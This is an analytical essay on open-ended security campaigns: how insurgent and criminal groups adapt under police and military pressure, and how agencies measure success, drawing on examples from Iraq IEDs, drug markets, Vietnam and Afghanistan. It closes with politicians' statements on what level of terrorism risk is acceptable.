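The command reports more operations each year. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* reported more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024. General Joshua Rudd, who took over the command in 2026, told Congress that it had carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, up 25 percent, and that he expected a higher total in 2026. He did not elaborate on the figures, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). A mission might be a month spent searching an ally's network or a brief attack on a foreign server, so the total is a poor measure even of the command's effort.

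On 6 March 2026 the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which promised to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks and to "erode their capacity and capabilities". This is the language of degradation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrored earlier government policy, and Erica Lonergan, writing in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, traced its emphasis on offence back to 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* criticised the strategy for not mentioning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Those governments can therefore learn little from it about which of their operations would bring the strongest response.

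More organisations are also joining the contest. In August 2026 the White House authorised private companies to take part in offensive cyber operations against transnational groups under government direction. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings that this could cause escalation and make it harder to tell who was behind an attack. The FBI carried out 50 coordinated operations against hackers between the start of 2025 and September 2026, according to *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* (Matishak, 2026), but the head of its cyber division said the pace of hacking by criminals and states was still increasing.

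Cyber Command has also taken on more work in conventional military campaigns. It supported the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the war against Iran that began the following month. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reported that Sutton now sees cyber operations as part of wider warfare as well as a way to counter hackers. She said demand for them "far exceeds the supply we have".

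The 2018 vision listed the strain on scarce specialists as one of its two main risks. Rudd told Congress that the existing force was ready but too small for the threats it faced. A team helping to prepare an air strike cannot also hunt for intruders or disrupt a botnet, and criminals like TrickBot's operators can rebuild within weeks.

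## How armed and criminal groups adapt under pressure

Groups that survive a long campaign against them usually change. Hamas rearmed with longer-range rockets between its rounds with Israel, and Mexico's big cartels split into smaller groups. The term "adaptation" covers two processes: learning, in which a group's members change how they work, and selection, in which the police catch careless members or break up weak groups and the careful ones remain. Both make the average opponent harder to catch, so they look much the same from outside.

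### Learning and selection

The political scientist Dominic Johnson (2009) argued in *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare* that selection requires fighters to differ from one another, the enemy to remove some types of fighter more than others, and recruits to copy the survivors.

Suppose a group has 50 careful members, who each carry out three attacks a year, and 50 careless members, who each carry out one. Every year the police catch 10 percent of the careful members and 40 percent of the careless ones. After two years, the careful share has risen from 50 to 69 percent, and the average member carries out 2.4 attacks a year instead of two, although nobody has learned anything. But the group has lost about 40 percent of its members, so its total has fallen from 200 attacks a year to about 140. If it recruits enough people to return to 100 members and the newcomers copy the survivors,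 the total rises to about 240.

In this example, selection makes the group more dangerous only because the group can replace its losses. If the police concentrate on catching the most skilled members, such as bomb-makers, selection instead lowers the group's average skill.

To tell the processes apart, an investigator needs to follow the same people over time.

| What to check | If members are learning | If selection is at work |
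|---|---|---|
| Habits of the same individuals | They change | They stay the same |
| Timing of the change | It can follow news of someone else's arrest | It follows the group's own losses |
| Variety of methods | It may grow as members experiment | It shrinks as the careless disappear |

*Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (2007) examined a Montreal group whose calls the police intercepted for two years. The police seized 11 drug shipments in that time but arrested nobody until the end. The group's pattern of communication changed before the arrests, so they cannot explain it. It is more likely that the traffickers learned from the seizures, though they may also have pushed out partners they blamed for the losses.

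Colombia is harder to interpret. RUSI's *How the Weak Won the War on Drugs* describes how the drug trade there fragmented into many small organisations. Traffickers may have learned from the fall of the Medellín and Cali cartels that size attracts attention, but the state may also have destroyed the large organisations and left the small ones.

The best police response depends on how a group adapts. Police gain by hiding and varying their methods against people who learn quickly. If a group changes mainly because its careless members get caught, the police also need ways to catch the careful ones.

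### Competitive adaptation

Michael Kenney, a political scientist who studied Colombian traffickers, calls their contest with the police competitive adaptation. Each side gathers information about the other and changes its practices, which forces the other to respond. In *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, Kenney argued that trafficking organisations store what they learn in routines, procedures and shared memory, and keep the innovations that work well enough. An organisation can therefore keep using a smuggler's methods after losing the smuggler. The remaining traffickers can even learn from a failed shipment, since evidence at a trial may reveal how the police found it.

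Police agencies learn too, but they face more obstacles. A trafficker with a few partners can change a route in a day, while an agency may need a new budget, legal approval and the agreement of other agencies. Kenney's *From Pablo to Osama* also warns of "competency traps", in which policymakers keep using militarised enforcement without asking whether it can produce the results they want. Agencies get better at raids with practice, which makes another raid more attractive than an unfamiliar method that might work better.

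Dominic Johnson found similar obstacles in the American army in Iraq. Its soldiers used standard weapons and tactics, needed approval from above and went home after a limited tour. Insurgents stayed, fought in their own way and posted tips online after attacks. An American Air Force officer in Afghanistan told him that the enemy needed only 14 days to adapt to a new American tactic. If that is right, the army has an advantage only about 8 percent of the time if it takes six months to introduce each tactic, and nearly half the time if it takes a month.

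Johnson went further and argued that weaker sides generally adapt faster, because they are more varied and suffer heavier losses. The evidence for this is thin. He showed that American forces killed or captured no more insurgents for each soldier they lost in 2006 than in 2003, but that ratio does not measure how fast either side was adapting. Histories of adaptation also mostly cover groups that lasted, even though roughly half of terrorist groups do not survive their first year.

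The army could also learn. In the four years to 2005, its centre for collecting lessons catalogued 6,200 observations, and brigades shared questions and advice on secure web pages. The same Air Force officer noticed that units became better at reducing casualties from roadside bombs the longer they stayed, so some of that experience left with them at each rotation.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

After the American invasion of 2003, Iraqi insurgents made roadside bombs from old artillery shells and set them off with electronics from doorbells, car alarms and toy cars. The Americans fitted their convoys with jammers to block the radio signals. By April 2005, according to The Washington Times (2005), insurgents had switched to cordless and mobile phones, whose signals were harder to jam, or to setting off the bombs by wire.

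The Americans also bolted armour onto their vehicles. Insurgents responded with shaped charges that could pierce it and with larger bombs buried under the road. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Rick Atkinson, 2007) recounts how one of these buried bombs destroyed a 26-ton armoured carrier on 3 August 2005. Excerpts from Atkinson's articles in Small Wars Journal report that officials then realised such a bomb could demolish any American combat vehicle. The army later brought in vehicles with V-shaped hulls, which deflect a blast from below.

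By July 2007 the Pentagon's office for defeating roadside bombs had received about $6 billion. In Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007), an official there said "you're always playing catch-up". In Iraq, though, the Americans were catching up. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* describes a new jammer that could detect and block signals much more precisely, and reports that by that summer roadside bombs had become rare in large parts of the country. The arrival of more American troops and the decision of many Sunni tribes to turn against al-Qaeda also contributed. In Afghanistan, meanwhile, insurgents made crude bombs from wood and fertiliser, many of which used no radio signal that a jammer could block.

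Much of this adaptation came from learning. Bomb designs that first appeared in Chechnya spread to Iraq and Afghanistan, so bombers there could copy a working method without losing people to test it. Selection probably also helped, since bombers who made mistakes were more likely to die or go to prison.

Each change also had drawbacks for the insurgents. A wire can lead soldiers to the person at the other end, and a deeply buried bomb needs more explosive and takes longer to bury. The jammers were useful even where they failed to stop the bombs, because they pushed bombers towards slower and riskier methods.

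### The progress curve

The timing of attacks also seems to show insurgents improving. In 2011 Neil Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) published a paper in *Science* on the intervals between fatal attacks. For Afghanistan and Iraq, they counted days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province, and described the gaps between those days with a formula:

tₙ = t₁ × n^(−b)

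Here t₁ is the gap between the first two fatal days, tₙ is the nth gap, and b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. If t₁ is 100 days and b is 0.7, the tenth gap is 100 × 10^(−0.7), or about 20 days. The first ten gaps then add up to about 400 days, compared with 1,000 if the insurgents had kept their original pace. This is called a progress curve, and factories often follow it too, with workers finishing each aircraft faster than the last.

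*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), a preprint by the same researchers, attributes the curve to a race between the insurgents and the army. They assumed that the insurgents' lead rises or falls with equal probability at each step, and that a larger lead brings more frequent fatal days. After n steps, the typical lead is proportional to the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. The lead and b would both stay near zero if the army matched every advance, while b would be 1 if nobody opposed the insurgents. The values for real provinces were scattered around 0.5.

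The researchers also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to speed up more, and used this to predict later fatal days. For a first gap of 100 days, their line for Afghanistan gives a b of about 0.57 and a tenth gap of about 27 days. Some of this pattern may come from the fitting, because early gaps that happen to be long make the fitted curve start higher and fall more steeply.

Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reported the result as a learning curve, but Neil Johnson wrote in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (2011) that it need not involve learning. The gaps between attacks could also shrink because the insurgents had more fighters or because the army had changed its behaviour.

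The curve also covers only a small part of the violence. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, notes that the researchers recorded about 440 fatal bomb attacks on American soldiers in Afghanistan, while military records showed at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or that troops had found. The data also left out attacks on civilians and Afghan forces, and only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days to produce a curve. The formula describes an escalation but cannot predict when it will end. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days grew longer again around the time of the American troop surge.

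Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar pattern among 910 groups worldwide. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 after its 12th and 21 after its 25th. They think the main cause is growth. In their model, each cell's planning time stays about the same, but each attack attracts recruits who form new cells, so the group as a whole attacks more often.

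Two of their findings support this. Groups that experts judged to be larger had shorter gaps between attacks. Experienced groups' attacks were also no deadlier than beginners', though they might have been if the groups were becoming more skilled. Neil Johnson objected that nobody has reliable counts of insurgents in each Afghan province, so the explanation is hard to test there. Selection could also shorten the later gaps. Fewer than a quarter of the groups carried out more than ten attacks, and if those groups were faster from the start, the median gap would fall even if no group sped up.

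If groups attack more often mainly because they grow, cutting recruitment should slow attacks more than disrupting training does. Clauset and Gleditsch thought the need for human planners would limit even cyberterrorism, unless general artificial intelligence advanced.

### Simulated arrests in a Dutch cannabis network

In a 2014 study in *Scientific Reports*, Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot simulated how a criminal network recovers (summarised in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption*, 2016). They combined Dutch police intelligence, including informants' reports, with arrest records from the same region between January 2008 and January 2012. They mapped who was connected to whom, selected the people involved in growing cannabis, and sorted them by role. Coordinators and the owners of shops selling growing equipment held the business together. Specialists did jobs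 such as tampering with the electricity supply.

The researchers then removed people from the simulated network in five ways. Two strategies targeted the people with the most useful connections, two targeted those with valuable skills or roles, and one removed people at random. After the removals, the network repaired itself under one of three sets of rules. None of the strategies disrupted it effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. This is probably because the original network was badly organised and had never needed to improve. When members had to replace lost partners, they formed better connections.

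In network research, "efficient" usually means that few intermediaries separate any two members, so a more efficient network does not necessarily grow more cannabis. The result also depends on the model's rules for how networks repair themselves. A model in which members can always find replacements will make arrests look futile. That assumption is reasonable for common roles, and *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, notes that criminals often find replacements among relatives and people they already know. It is less safe for rare specialists. Lambiotte (2025) also warned that police data on secret networks are often incomplete and unreliable, so the network map itself may be wrong.

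Duijn and colleagues recommended consistent police pressure over a long period. They expected a network to become more visible as it recovered, which would help the police identify replacement members.

Newer Dutch research suggests the opposite about visibility. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a study that combined police intelligence with a model in which criminals weigh the benefits of working together against the risk of detection. Under pressure, networks broke into smaller, more specialised groups that were harder to see and sometimes temporarily more active. Both findings could be right if members expose themselves while looking for new partners, then become harder to watch once they have settled into smaller groups. The weeks after a raid would then be the best time for surveillance.

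### What secrecy costs

Pressure can also damage a group in ways that don't show up in its membership numbers. Criminals need to communicate, but every contact gives the police a chance to find them.

In a group of ten people who all know one another, any two can talk directly, but one who confesses can name the other nine. If the ten form a chain instead, each can name at most two others. But a message between two members then passes along 3.7 links on average instead of one, and it may arrive late or garbled. Arresting anyone between the two ends also cuts the chain in two.

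Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, saw this trade-off in a real drug network. The police arrested a key member partway through an investigation, then kept listening to the others for another year. The remaining members kept trafficking, but they chose security over efficiency by speaking less and using intermediaries more. Since the police followed the same network before and after the arrest, much of the change probably came from members learning.

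The trade-off may also keep criminal businesses small. Public Safety Canada also summarises German customs cases from the cigarette black market of the 1990s, of which 91.6 percent involved a single registered suspect and none involved more than 17. The trade-off may not explain these numbers, though, because selling a few cartons on a street does not take many people, and customs officers may have missed the suppliers behind the sellers.

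Secrecy can severely hamper armed groups, as it did the militants in Pakistan who feared American drones. A group may become less dangerous even if it learns to hide from drones very well, because its members spend their time hiding.

Trust is also easier to damage than to replace. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) describes a simulation built from 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of an online black market. Removing the most important users worked well on a large scale. When the police could reach only a small part of the market, removing many poorly connected users or flooding the market with confusing signals deterred more deals. The result comes only from a simulation, but it fits the police operation against LockBit, which did more lasting damage to the gang's relationship with its affiliates than to its servers.

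### When pressure does more harm than good to a group

If the police can strike a network again before it settles into a new arrangement, they can largely ignore its ability to adapt. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence* makes this point about networks in general. Suppose an armed group has six bomb-makers and can train two more a year. If the police catch one a year, the number keeps growing, but if they catch four, the group has none left after three years, even if those still free learn from each arrest.

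Long pauses in pressure help a group adapt, as the years between Israel's large operations in Gaza helped Hamas. A refuge, such as the one ISIS had in the Syrian desert before its decline, also helps, because members need somewhere to practise and make mistakes without getting caught.

The effect of an arrest also depends on the kind of knowledge the group loses. A group can copy software or a bomb design in minutes and send it abroad, so arresting the person who made it may achieve little. It is much harder to replace someone whose skill took years of practice, or a broker trusted by two gangs that are suspicious of each other. Arrests do the most damage when police can identify such people and no relative or old associate can take their place.

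Young groups are the most vulnerable because they have few members, routines or trusted contacts to fall back on. In the Dutch cannabis simulation, police did better against a recently established network than an old one. Clauset and Gleditsch suggested that a government might respond overwhelmingly to a new terrorist group's first attack, before recruits arrive. They also warned that this could serve the group's goals, as it would if the crackdown attracted recruits.

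## Measuring success in campaigns without an end

Unlike a campaign fought for victory, a campaign to manage a threat never reaches an end that shows whether it succeeded. Officials decide each year whether to continue, change their methods or spend the money elsewhere, and they rely almost entirely on their own measurements. A bad measure can therefore keep a failing campaign going for a long time.

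Agencies tend to prefer output measures, such as arrests, to outcome measures, such as deaths. A police chief can count the day's arrests that night, but may need two years of figures to see whether a neighbourhood has become safer. It can also seem fairer to judge a commander by arrests, which depend mainly on the police, than by murders, which depend on feuds, jobs and drug prices as well. Cyber Command's yearly mission totals have the same appeal.

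Outputs are worth measuring because they show whether a plan was carried out. If shootings don't fall, a mayor needs to know whether the plan failed or the police never carried it out. But agencies make a mistake when they treat outputs as results.

### The body count in Vietnam

The American army in Vietnam had no front line to measure its progress by, so it relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead its units reported. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost men faster than it could replace them. In April 1967 he told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces had reached it in most of South Vietnam. Nine months later, about 80,000 communist troops attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet offensive.

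The counts were unreliable, which was part of the problem. Officers' careers depended on them, and 61 percent of the American generals who answered a 1974 survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, said units had often inflated them. The counts also included many civilians. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, one division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead had been civilians.

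Even an honest body count would have misled Westmoreland, because he needed to compare losses with recruitment, and roughly 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, objected that the military left part-time militia out of its estimate of enemy strength but included them among the dead, which made the enemy look closer to exhaustion than it was. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, pointed out in 1967 that the communists started most of the fights. They could therefore fight less whenever their losses became too heavy, and a high body count partly reflected how much they had chosen to fight.

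### Cocaine seizures and prices

Police around the world seize more cocaine than ever, and much more gets past them. The UN drug office (UNODC)'s *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* estimates that producers made 4,100 tonnes in 2024 (range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times the 2014 level. Seizures rose almost in step with production. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* gives a correlation of 0.95 between the two from 2005 to 2024, where 1 would be a perfect match. Record seizures are therefore no sign of a shrinking supply, though the correlation does not prove that one drives the other, because any two quantities that grow for 20 years will correlate strongly.

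Rising drug seizures are not a sign of success, even when the police catch a larger share of what is shipped. Suppose traffickers ship 1,000 tonnes of cocaine and the police seize 200. Later the traffickers ship 4,000 tonnes and the police seize 1,000. Seizures have risen fivefold and the police now catch a quarter of the total instead of a fifth, yet 3,000 tonnes get through instead of 800. The real figures may be similar. According to UNODC's *Global cocaine market*, the amount left for consumption after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

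Falling seizures are just as ambiguous. EUDA's *Cocaine* (2026), a review by the EU's drugs agency, reports that EU countries seized 330 tonnes of cocaine in 2024, down from 419 the year before. But the number of seizures rose, and GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), by a research group on organised crime, explains that traffickers had switched to loads of under 100 kilograms so that they would lose less in each interception. Wholesale prices in Belgium and the Netherlands also fell, from around €25,000 a kilogram to about €15,000 or €16,000 in 2025. If tighter port controls had made cocaine scarce, dealers would have had to pay more.

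A better measure is the purity-adjusted price, which is what a buyer pays for a gram of the pure drug:

purity-adjusted price = money paid ÷ (weight of powder × purity)

This matters because dealers often respond to changes in supply by adjusting purity or portion size instead of price. GI-TOC collected figures on what €50 buys on the street in five European countries. The table uses the midpoints of GI-TOC's ranges.

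| Period | Powder for €50 | Purity | Pure cocaine | Price per pure gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 0.95 g | 35% | 0.33 g | About €150 |
| 2025–2026 | 0.65 g | 75% | 0.49 g | About €103 |

Per gram of powder, cocaine became nearly half as expensive again. Per gram of pure cocaine, it became about a third cheaper.

However, the first row's purity figure of 35 percent looks too low for the years just before 2024, because EUDA reports national averages of 48 to 92 percent for that year. If the true figure was 60 percent, a pure gram used to cost about €88 and has since become more expensive. The longer official series is more reliable. It shows that average retail purity in Europe was 44 percent higher in 2024 than in 2014. That alone would make a pure gram 31 percent cheaper, and the street price also fell. This is still an approximation, since *Are the data good enough?* (Moeller,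 Haugen and Liem, 2026) points out that the price and purity figures may come from different samples.

American data support the same conclusion. The Drug Enforcement Administration seized 231 tonnes of cocaine in 2020 and 156 tonnes in 2024, according to DEA's *CY 2024 Annual Cocaine Report* (2025). Over the same years, the average purity of the powder and rock cocaine it tested rose from 54 to 84 percent. DEA tested only about a quarter of its powder and rock samples for purity in 2024, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

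The purity-adjusted price can also reveal a success. In late 2000, heroin suddenly became scarce in Australia, probably because the authorities had stopped large shipments in containers, Moore and Schnepel (2021) think. The street price doubled and purity fell from around 50 percent to below 20. The purity-adjusted price rose about fourfold, and opioid overdose deaths fell by about 60 percent and stayed low for years. Such cases are rare, and *Analysis of the UK Government’s 10-Year Drugs Strategy* cautions that nobody is sure why similar efforts elsewhere did not have the same effect. Still, higher purity-adjusted prices generally go with less drug-related harm, according to a rapid review of the research, *The relationship between drug price and purity and population level harm*, and the same can't be said of seizures.

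### Progress reports from Afghanistan

Congress appropriated more than $144 billion to rebuild Afghanistan after 2001. In July 2021, weeks before the Afghan government fell, the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) published *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly*, a review of how American agencies had judged their projects. It found that the agencies had tracked activities and outputs far more closely than outcomes, and that officials had at times treated the amount of money spent as a sign of progress.

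The title refers to a project that meets every target in its contract without contributing to the goal behind it. Suppose a contractor promises to train 500 police officers, on the theory that trained officers will make a district safer. The contractor trains all 500, and officials record a success. If half of them then desert or work for a local strongman, the theory was wrong, but the contract doesn't require anyone to check. SIGAR found that agencies did not always test such assumptions. Many had good evaluation policies on paper, and some collected far more data than they could use.

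The military had similar trouble rating the Afghan forces it was building. The Foreign Service Journal (2024) recounts that the Pentagon went through seven rating systems between 2010 and 2014, when the pressure to hand over to those forces was greatest, and then began to classify the results. Several of the changes let senior officials take credit for gains that existed almost entirely on paper. The Pentagon had one good reason for secrecy, because published ratings could show the Taliban which units were weak. But the frequent changes made it nearly impossible to tell whether the forces had improved.

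The American command also estimated the share of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts that the government controlled or influenced. This was closer to an outcome measure, and it fell from 72 percent in late 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018. The command then stopped producing the estimate, saying it was of little use for decisions. In August 2021 the Afghan army and police, which had about 300,000 members on paper, collapsed within days.

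### Quiet as evidence

Attacks are the most obvious outcome to count, but a lull may mean that an adversary is deterred or that it is preparing something larger, as Hamas was before October 2023.

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a new observation should change an estimate. It starts from the prior, which is how likely something seemed before the observation, then compares how likely the observation would be under each explanation.

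The following numbers are purely illustrative. Analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that an armed group is preparing a large attack and an 80 percent chance that it is deterred. A group preparing an attack would stay quiet this month with probability 0.9, because it does not want to provoke a raid. A deterred group would stay quiet with probability 0.8, since some of its members might fire a rocket without permission. The month passes quietly. Now imagine 1,000 such situations. The group is preparing an attack in 200 of them, and 180 of those are quiet. It is deterred in 800, and 640 of those are quiet. So 180 of the 820 quiet cases hide an attack:

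P(preparing, given quiet) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

The quiet month slightly raises the estimated probability of the attack. By the same arithmetic, a stray rocket would have lowered the estimate to about 11 percent, because a group planning a surprise would have tried harder to prevent one.

The estimate depends on the two middle numbers. If a group preparing an attack would stay quiet only half the time, perhaps because it had to test weapons in the open, the estimate falls to about 14 percent and quiet is reassuring. An official who relaxes after a calm month is assuming this, usually without noticing.

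A long calm isn't conclusive either, because the months are not independent evidence. A group that has decided to lie low in January will probably still be lying low in June, so the later months add little. Even if the months were independent, a year of quiet would raise the original 20 percent only to about 51 percent.

Analysts learn more from signs that are much more likely under one of the two explanations than the other. Suppose the group would rehearse a border crossing with probability 0.6 if it were preparing an attack and 0.1 if it were deterred. Seeing a rehearsal would then raise the estimated probability that it is preparing an attack from 22 to about 63 percent. A defender with a limited intelligence budget should spend it looking for this kind of evidence instead of recording another month without rockets.

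### Better measures

The best outcome measures track the harm the campaign is supposed to reduce, or something close to it, such as deaths, people driven from their homes or the purity-adjusted price of a drug. They also need data that the agency running the campaign does not control. In 2023, the DEA shifted its fentanyl testing towards seizures of more than 800 grams. *Fentanyl Purity and Overdose Decline* argues that this change may have mixed purer wholesale samples with street ones, distorting the national purity trend. Such distortion can happen without bad faith, because police choose which drugs to seize and test for their own purposes, so the samples do not represent the market.

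Wastewater testing offers a partial check on the police figures. Chemists measure the residue that people excrete after taking cocaine, which captures heavy users whom surveys miss. Moeller and colleagues report that the amount of residue in Amsterdam's wastewater has almost doubled since 2011. Police have no influence over the results, although tourists and commuters can distort them. Such alternatives matter because official reporting has large gaps. The Netherlands, one of Europe's main entry points for cocaine, reported no wholesale prices to the EU drugs agency from 2016 to 2023.

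Independent auditors can be wrong too. An article in War on the Rocks accused SIGAR of reckless reporting about an Afghan natural gas filling station, saying that nobody knew what the station had cost. The sensible response is to publish the underlying data so that others can find the mistakes.

A comparison area helps separate a campaign's effect from other changes. If attacks fall from 100 to 70 in a district with a new programme and from 100 to 85 in a similar district without one, the programme likely prevented 15 attacks, not 30. The comparison district has to be far enough away that attackers don't move there, because displaced attacks would make the programme look more effective than it is.

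Officials should also write down in advance what would count as failure. For example, a government could decide to end a port crackdown unless the purity-adjusted price rose by 20 percent within two years. The period has to be long enough that random variation is unlikely to be mistaken for progress. If attacks in a province occur independently and average four a month, about 9 percent of months will have one attack or none, so roughly one month a year will look like a breakthrough even though nothing has changed. If officials later want a different measure, they should keep reporting the old one beside it. That rule would have made the Pentagon's successive rating systems in Afghanistan much less misleading.

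It is better to fix the criteria for success in advance than to let officials choose them after they know the result. Fixed criteria can be too rigid. For example, a campaign might miss its target because war broke out in a neighbouring country. But officials would then have to explain publicly why the failure did not count.

How quickly an adversary could recover is the measure agencies neglect most. In the growth model, a group that recruits and loses members twice as fast as the illustrative one also settles at 4,000 members. The two may look equally strong for years, but if the pressure stops, the faster group reaches 9,000 members in about 2.6 years instead of 5.2. A defender can estimate recovery speed by recording how long the group takes to replace a commander, a weapons shipment or a server. Measuring only the area planted with coca would also have missed part of the growth in cocaine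 producers' capacity. The UNODC figures show that this area almost tripled between 2014 and 2024, but output more than quadrupled because each hectare yielded more.

### Attacks that never happened

Security officials often object that their real achievement cannot be measured, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen. If so, outcome measures will always undervalue prevention, and a legislature might cut a programme because it worked.

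The objection is right that researchers cannot identify the individual attacks a programme prevented. Where attacks are common, however, they can estimate how many it prevented by comparing similar places or weeks with and without the programme, as Johnston and Sarbahi did for drone strikes in Pakistan and Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues did for focused deterrence in Baltimore's Western district. These estimates are imperfect, but an agency that refuses to make them has no better basis for claiming success.

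Success is harder to measure when the disasters are rare. Suppose a country would suffer a catastrophic attack once in 20 years on average, and a programme may have halved that risk. Ten years without an attack would happen about 60 percent of the time if the programme did nothing and 78 percent of the time if it worked. Someone who began with even odds on whether it worked should therefore be only about 56 percent confident that it did after a decade without an attack. Waiting for attacks will not settle the question within an official's career, or possibly within a lifetime.

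Agencies usually measure success by counting foiled plots, an output measure that is easy to inflate. The count can give a cell with explosives and a planned attack date the same weight as an angry teenager whom an informer encouraged. It is more informative if independent reviewers grade each plot by how close it came to being carried out and by what else would have stopped it.

Defenders can also test their defenses by staging attacks themselves. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American inspectors had carried mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Without waiting for a real attack, the screeners' managers got a failure rate that they could try to reduce, though the tests did not show how many terrorists were trying to board aircraft.

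## How much terrorism risk the public and politicians accept

A government that manages terrorism has to decide how much of it to accept and whether to tell the public. Most politicians promise to defeat terrorists even when their officials do not expect to. Three politicians who broke with this practice, in Britain, the United States and France, met an angry response.

### Maudling, Kerry and Valls

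At the end of a visit to Northern Ireland on 15 December 1971, Britain's home secretary, Reginald Maudling, told reporters he did not think one could speak of eliminating the IRA completely. He said the security forces aimed to reduce its violence to "something like an acceptable level". People usually shorten this to "an acceptable level of violence", leaving out "something like". Seven weeks earlier, according to Hansard (1971), the record of Parliament, he had told MPs that the policy was "to defeat terrorism". The army may have changed his mind. In a broadcast transcript held by PRONI (1971), Northern Ireland's public record office, the Guardian reporter Simon Winchester linked the admission to Maudling's talks with the army's commander in Northern Ireland, and said some officers had already been saying the same.

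Maudling made the remark soon after a series of deadly attacks. According to CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict, loyalist bombers killed 15 people in a Belfast bar on 4 December, an IRA bomb killed two adults and two children on 11 December, and gunmen killed a senator at his home the next day. Ian Paisley, a hardline unionist politician, replied to Maudling that no level of violence was acceptable, and Northern Ireland's opposition parties boycotted him. Eight days after the remark, the prime minister, Edward Heath, visited Northern Ireland and said he was determined to end the violence.

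The remark did Maudling little harm. He lost responsibility for Northern Ireland in March 1972 because, according to Hansard (1972), London was taking over the province's government, which was too much work for a home secretary. He resigned that July over his links to a corrupt architect, but his policy continued. Butcher's *An Acceptable Level of Violence* describes how British governments in the 1970s tried to "normalise" the conflict by ending detention without trial, treating IRA violence as ordinary crime and relying more on local forces. Deaths peaked at about 480 in 1972, fell to roughly 100 a year by the late 1970s, and stayed near that level for much of the next decade.

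Three weeks before the 2004 election, John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, told the New York Times Magazine that for Americans to feel safe again, the country had to get back to a place where "terrorists are not the focus of our lives, but they're a nuisance". In the same passage, reprinted in Salon's *The terrorist “nuisance”* (2004), he compared terrorism to prostitution and illegal gambling, which the police can reduce but never end. Kerry was describing a goal, but eleven days later a CNN anchor discussed the remark as if he had called the existing threat a nuisance. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Real “Nuisance?”* (2004) criticized the anchor for this and for naming the wrong magazine.

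President Bush replied that his own goal was to defeat terror, and The American Spectator's *The American Chamberlain* likened Kerry to the prime minister who appeased Hitler. Yet in a television interview in August, Bush had said he did not think the war on terror could be won. Democrats attacked him, and he took it back the next day. Even a New York Sun columnist who distrusted Kerry's foreign policy thought, in *Why John Kerry Scares Me*, that Kerry's goal was right and that Bush was wrong to attack it.

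Kerry lost by about 2.5 percentage points. An exit poll cited in The New York Review of Books found that 32 percent of Bush's supporters called terrorism the most important issue, compared with 5 percent of Kerry's. But Bush had led on terrorism long before the interview, so the poll does not show how many votes Kerry lost because of one word in it.

On 15 July 2016, hours after a man drove a truck into a holiday crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, French prime minister Manuel Valls said that France was going to have to live with terrorism ("la France va devoir vivre avec le terrorisme"). Farivar (2016), in *'Learn to Live With Terrorism' Strikes Some as Good Advice*, quoted him in the common English version, as saying that France "should learn to" live with it, which turns a prediction into advice. A RAND analyst told Farivar that he agreed with Valls, while a conservative website objected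 to the "defeatist tone".

Three days later a crowd in Nice booed Valls before and after a minute's silence. Euronews' *French leaders jeered during tribute to Nice victims* (2016) reported shouts of "where were the police", so some of the anger was about security on the night, and any prime minister might have faced it. That week, answering a parliamentary question by Yves Nicolin (2016), Valls promised "nous vaincrons le terrorisme" (we will defeat terrorism). He lost his party's presidential primary that winter, though his labour reforms had already made him unpopular on the left.

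### Why Britain's written strategy caused less trouble

Britain's counterterrorism strategy, CONTEST, has aimed since 2003 to reduce the risk from terrorism so that people can live "freely and with confidence". The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) similarly admits that the government cannot reduce the risk to zero or prevent every attack. Suella Braverman, then home secretary, repeated the aim in the Commons the next day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Contest* (2023), and no scandal followed.

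The wording probably helped, because calling a risk "acceptable" leads people to ask who is accepting the deaths and how many, while a promise to reduce risk doesn't specify a level. CONTEST also says that people get an open society in return for the remaining risk. Braverman's foreword promised to "ensure terrorists do not succeed", so readers who wanted toughness could find it a few pages before the admission that some risk remains.

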